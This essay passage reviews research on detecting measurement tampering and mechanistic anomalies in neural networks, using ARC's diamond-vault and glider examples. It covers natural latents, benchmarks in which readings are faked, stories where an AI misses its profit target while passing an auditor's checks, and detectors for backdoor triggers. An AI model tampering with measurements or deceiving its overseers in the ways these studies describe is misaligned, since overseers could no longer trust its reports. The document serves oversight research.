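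Suppose that X₁ is a camera's picture and X₂ is the reading of a scale, and that Alice's latent variable Λ is whether a diamond is present. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, neither observation tells us anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from either observation alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

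If both instruments are reliable, the diamond's presence meets both conditions. We can tell from either reading whether the diamond is there, and the remaining variations, such as noise in the picture and small errors in the weight, are unrelated to each other. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas, which we can estimate from any sufficiently large part of the gas.

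The guarantee also requires Bob's variable to satisfy mediation, so it must account for everything the two observations have in common. That includes Alice's variable, because each observation reveals it. Bob's variable must therefore contain the information in Alice's.

The theorem also shows that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. If Alice's variable must be computable from whatever Bob uses, it must be computable from X₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

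Natural latents offer an attractive answer to the problem of the glider gun. Many variables make the readings of A and B independent, including a complete history of the grid, but the theorem implies that a natural latent is the smallest of them, in the sense that all the others contain it. It would not include how a glider formed, because you can't tell from a single reading whether the glider came from a gun. Choosing the smallest variable therefore serves much of the same purpose as choosing the latest common cause in ARC's approach.

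### One bit is too little

ARC's sensors report only one bit at a time. Let X₁ be whether A fires at a certain step, and X₂ whether B fires 100 steps later. All four combinations of firing and not firing can happen. If f₁(X₁) must always equal f₂(X₂), then both functions must be constant, and so must Λ. A constant can't explain why the readings are correlated, so no exact natural latent exists.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, in which a small amount of uncertainty about Λ may remain after each reading. We can test it with ARC's illustrative rates, if we assume that a glider always sets off both sensors and that all other firings are independent. A glider then crosses both sensors on about 0.0099% of steps, and the uncertainty about whether one has crossed is as follows:

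| What we know | Uncertainty in bits | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reading | 0.00146 | 100% |
| That A fired or didn't | 0.00047 | 32% |
| Both readings | 0.000007 | 0.5% |

The two readings together almost determine the answer, but redundancy requires each reading to determine it alone. When A fires, a glider goes on to cross B only about 10% of the time. Once we know Bob's variable, the theorem allows up to 0.00093 bits of uncertainty to remain, twice the figure for a single reading. That is 64% of the original uncertainty, so the guarantee is weak. The small absolute numbers are also misleading. A variable that carries no information about gliders satisfies redundancy perfectly and, because gliders are so rare, misses mediation by only 0.00054 bits.

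Richer observations can help. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty, out of a possible 1, about the result of the first. With one flip in each batch, it would leave 0.92 bits.

A's complete record is similarly more informative than a single firing. When a glider passes centrally over a sensor, that cell is alive for four steps, dead for three, and alive for one more. This gives the record 11110001, which other events would produce less often. But even a perfect camera at A couldn't show whether there was debris further along the path, so we can't work out from A alone whether a glider crosses both sensors. If the sensors were only a few cells apart, nearly every glider that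 crossed one would cross the other, and the condition would come much closer to holding.

ARC's proposal doesn't need each reading to reveal the glider, because its argument can use everything in the model's computation. This difference matters even more for fakes, because if Λ is exactly a function of the camera's picture, a perfect fake picture gives the same Λ as a real diamond. In the approximate version, fakes can be so rare that they fall within the permitted error, and the theorem doesn't determine what Λ should be when one occurs. ARC's rule is designed to use that rarity.

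X₁ and X₂ could be two regions of the grid inside the predictor instead of sensor readings, and a fake and a real glider would look different there. But the theorem applies only if Alice and Bob agree on the two observations and their probabilities, and the scientists can't name regions of a grid they have never seen.

The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell say Alice and Bob would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. They expect many kinds of mind to use natural latents, because a system with limited capacity to pass on information should favour the smallest variable that links two observations. Similarly, a system that can't rely on any single input should favour a variable it can recover from several inputs. They support this with evidence that researchers can find recognisable concepts in trained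 networks and can often merge parts of different networks successfully. This suggests that concepts often converge, but it doesn't show that a particular network's variables satisfy mediation, which the guarantee requires.

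## What have experiments on trained models found?

Researchers have built small versions of the vault and trained detectors on the internal states of real networks. These detectors look for statistical patterns, not the kind of explanation ARC wants, but the experiments bear on two questions about gliders: whether a detector can distinguish a real thing from readings that falsely indicate it, and whether it still accepts the real thing when it arises in a new way.

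### A diamond in a Python list

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the vault into thousands of short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains an object called Diamond. A "protector" takes one to four actions and a "robber" takes three to five. The program then prints three readings: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description of the contents. In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness. The protector has rewritten the functions that report shine and contents, so all three readings still indicate a diamond.

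Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, all three readings indicate a diamond and it is there. The training data include 5,000 trusted programs, which use only simple actions that never produce a fake positive, and 20,000 untrusted programs, which also use more complicated actions. About 10% of the untrusted programs are fake positives and 40% are real ones, but the training data don't label which are which. Many of the untrusted real positives involve actions that never occur in the trusted programs, so the diamond can survive in unfamiliar ways, much as a glider can come from a gun.

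A language model, the predictor, first learns to predict the readings from the text of the program. Most of the detectors are probes, simple classifiers that use the predictor's internal numbers. Each detector's score is its AUROC, which here is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen real positive higher than a randomly chosen fake. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Three further tasks have the same structure:

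| Task | What happens in a fake positive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | The diamond is gone, but all three readings indicate one. | Four methods beat the simple baselines. |
| Stories | An AI misses its profit target, but three checks by an auditor suggest success. | Three methods beat the baselines. |
| Rewritten text | A condition doesn't hold, but the text has all three features that the condition would have added. | Two methods beat the baselines. |
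| Program testing | A function passes all its tests but is wrong. | No method beat the simplest baselines. |

On the last three tasks, every method fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers. The paper is inconsistent about the diamond, in one place describing the best methods as close to that probe and in another as not close.

GPT-4 wrote the stories, and they include real successes that look suspicious, such as an AI that really earns the money but does so by hacking or forgery. Some methods that used only trusted labels scored well below 0.5 here, so they tended to rate fakes above real successes. This is a practical example of labels that fit more than one concept. In an easier version, the trusted stories were more varied and real successes seldom sounded like tampering. Two of the methods solved that version, as far as Roger and colleagues could measure.

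### Three ways to look for a fake

The method that did best overall uses failed tampering, which can leave the readings in conflict. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish programs with conflicting readings from trusted programs, then applied it to programs whose readings all indicate a diamond. The method scored 0.93 on the diamond task.

A simpler probe learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, which may be real or fake. Roger and colleagues hoped that fakes would differ more from the trusted positives than unfamiliar real cases would, and the probe scored 0.91. This works only if tampering is more unusual than a new defence, but a glider gun could easily be more unusual than a crude fake.

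Exclusion fine-tuning is closer to ARC's idea of a common cause. The language model learns to predict each reading and also whether all three will be positive. Roger and colleagues train this combined prediction without the untrusted cases in which all three readings are positive. The model should still learn from trusted cases to connect the diamond with the combined prediction, but no case should train it to connect three separate tricks with that prediction. In an argument about tampering, ARC similarly wants to be able to leave out the step that connects the separate tricks.

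This method scored 0.89 on the diamond task and did poorly on the stories. Training only the combined prediction, without those cases, gave 0.90. Roger and colleagues therefore doubt that their explanation accounts for the result. The experiment doesn't show that the network had a variable for the diamond that served as the common cause.

In another result, the probe for failed tampering may have acted like the human simulator, the reporter that outputs what a person would conclude. The probe failed on a version of the stories that states whether the auditor's checks will disagree and whether the auditor will find evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues suggest that it may have learned whether the auditor would find evidence, instead of whether anyone had tampered. If so, even a probe with access to the predictor's internal state can learn the wrong concept. Training a whole new model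 to predict evidence of tampering worked much better, with some variants scoring 0.90 to 0.95.

### New actions in the vault

In the nearest thing to a glider-gun test in these experiments, Roger and colleagues left a quarter of the complicated actions out of all the training data, then tested the detectors on programs that contained them. The scores were similar to those for familiar actions, even when programs used only the new ones.

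This is encouraging, but the new actions could help either the protector or the robber, and one score covers both, so it doesn't measure how many diamonds a detector would reject because of an unfamiliar defence. The evaluation also omits programs in which the diamond is safe but something else would have made one of the readings positive anyway. For example, a rock of the same hardness might lie beside the diamond. These are the cases in which a reading has two possible causes, and they made up half of the generated data.

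People using a detector also have to decide how suspicious a case must be before they reject it. Roger and colleagues tried to choose a threshold that would let 5% of fakes through, without using the true labels. Their best probe let 3.8% through. As a rough estimate, if the ratings of real diamonds and fakes follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 that accepts 3.8% of fakes will reject about 38% of real diamonds.

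None of these scores shows how well a detector would work in the worst case. The programs and stories were fixed in advance, so no AI system was searching for a plan to get past the detector. Roger and colleagues expect their simple methods to fail seriously in some important cases of tampering.

### The same answer for a different reason

Johnston and colleagues studied a purer form of ARC's question, in which a model may give the same answer for two different reasons. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name such as Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer too. They trained each model separately on each of a dozen tasks, including arithmetic, science questions and judging the sentiment of a text.

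The original version of these tasks used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. Johnston and colleagues used sixteen Alice-like names and sixteen Bob-like names. The trusted questions came from the easiest quarter and used four Alice-like names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used twelve other names of each kind. Because even the normal test questions were unfamiliar, a detector that flagged everything unfamiliar equally would score only 0.5.

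The detectors used several kinds of internal feature. Some used the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes a prompt. Others used estimates of how the answer would change if the output of one part of the network were replaced by its average. A third kind of feature came from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of features. One rule for scoring these features, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a case lies from the average of the trusted cases, allowing for how much those cases vary in each direction. Another, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its neighbours are.

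The average and best AUROC scores varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88* | 1.00* | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
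| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52* | 0.58* |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53* | 0.56* |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42* | 0.57* |

An asterisk marks a model that hadn't properly learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name. We can learn little from low scores in those cases, because there was hardly any unusual behaviour to detect. But both models did learn the faulty rule for sentiment, and the average detector still did no better than guessing. The best scores also overstate what a user could expect, since the user wouldn't know in advance which detector to choose.

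On Mistral, the highest-scoring detector that used only trusted questions averaged 0.86 on questions where both rules give the same answer and 0.84 on questions where they disagree. This is the most relevant result because it shows that the detector didn't depend on the answer looking wrong, and a detector for fake diamonds can't depend on that either.

It is less clear what the detectors recognised. For modular addition, Mistral had barely learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, yet the detectors still separated the two kinds well, so they may have responded to some other difference between the prompts. Using more names also lowered the scores on most of the tasks, which suggests that some of the earlier success came from recognising names.

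Trying many detectors gave few independent chances of success. On Mistral, scores from the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 when both used activations. Detectors based on the effects of changing the network were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activations didn't improve the results.

The data also included an accidental test of harmless novelty. In two tasks, nearly all the correct answers were "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones. Mistral's detectors averaged 0.91 on the task about city populations and 0.52 on the one with science questions. A large change in ordinary cases therefore doesn't always prevent detection, but the results don't show when it will. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm, and that high-stakes uses would probably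 need better detectors and tests.

### Which cases depend on the same weights?

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small changes to a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, instead of looking for patterns in its activations. After each change, they measure how poorly the altered network reproduces its original answer to each case. If two cases depend on the same weights, these errors should rise and fall together. A new case is suspicious if its errors don't follow those of the trusted cases.

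This method comes closer to testing whether a familiar mechanism produced an answer. On the quirky arithmetic task, it separated Alice from Bob perfectly. Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so for him 12 + 14 is 36. But the test used only the two original names and questions no harder than the trusted ones, so it left out most of the harmless novelty that Johnston and colleagues had included.

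Most of the study concerns backdoors, which are hidden triggers trained into a network. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must use weights that can change without affecting trusted answers, because ordinary testing would otherwise reveal it. They confirmed that the backdoor mostly used such weights in a small network of about 12,500 weights.

The same reasoning could apply to a harmless mechanism that the trusted cases never use. Suppose a network has learned how glider guns work, but no trusted case contains a gun. Changing the weights that represent guns wouldn't affect the trusted answers, so a gun's glider might look as suspicious as a backdoor. But if the network used the same weights for every glider once it had left its source, the method might accept the gun's glider. The experiments don't settle which is more likely.

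Lyons Keenan and colleagues also used a modified version of their method to detect unfamiliar images. On a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object, it scored 0.87 for images fairly similar to the training images and 0.90 for very different ones. These are good scores for finding unfamiliar inputs, but they suggest the method might wrongly reject gliders made by guns. They don't measure such false alarms directly, because the unfamiliar images don't belong to any of the ten kinds, whereas a gun's glider is still a glider. A closer test would use an unusual photograph of an aeroplane that the network recognises correctly.

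The study also tested the method with imperfect trusted data. In an image network with a backdoor, the basic version of the method scored 0.984 when the trusted set was clean. The score fell to 0.979 when 1% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, and to 0.931 at 5%. ARC's rule, by contrast, loses its guarantee as soon as fakes exceed the share that an argument may leave out. The gradual decline is helpful in practice, but the score is an average over many images and doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular fake.

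### A perfect score can hide false alarms

No known experiment has directly measured false alarms on cases like a gun's glider. An AUROC score can't replace that measurement, because it depends only on how a detector ranks cases. Suppose a detector gives ordinary gliders a suspicion rating of about 1, gliders from guns about 5, and fakes about 6. If it ranks every fake above every gun's glider, its AUROC for separating the two is a perfect 1, even though it rates guns' gliders as much more suspicious than ordinary ones.

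The scientists still have to choose a threshold. Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention one option, which is to set it so that the detector flags 5% of trusted cases. If those cases are all ordinary gliders, the threshold will be only slightly above 1, and the detector will reject every glider from a gun. A threshold of 5.5 would accept gliders from guns and still reject the fakes, but the scientists can't find it without examples of guns or fakes. Unlabelled examples might help if the ratings formed clear groups, as Roger and colleagues' threshold method assumes, but the scientists would still have to decide which groups to accept.

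### Networks trained on the Game of Life

Several researchers have trained networks on the Game of Life, though for a different purpose. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) studies whether networks can learn an update rule and apply it over several steps. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) focuses on a single step and improves learning by changing the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input.

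A small network can represent the rules. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) describes one such network, with two layers and 23 adjustable parameters, that can compute a step exactly. If we applied this network 1,000 times and kept only the states of two cells, we would have a neural version of the simulator in ARC's example. The cells would be easy to find in it, because the network takes a grid as input and returns a grid.

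ARC's scientists never show their model a grid, and without one the rules would be much harder to learn. These papers concern whether networks can learn or represent the rules. No known study has probed a Life-trained network for gliders, and no known published work has run ARC's glider test on a learned model, with or without a glider gun.

Researchers could run a first test even on the 23-parameter network. They would collect A-B patterns from random grids, build a detector from them, and then put a glider gun on the diagonal. Unlike the scientists in ARC's example, they could see the whole grid, so they could count how many of the gun's gliders the detector rejected and how many fakes it accepted.
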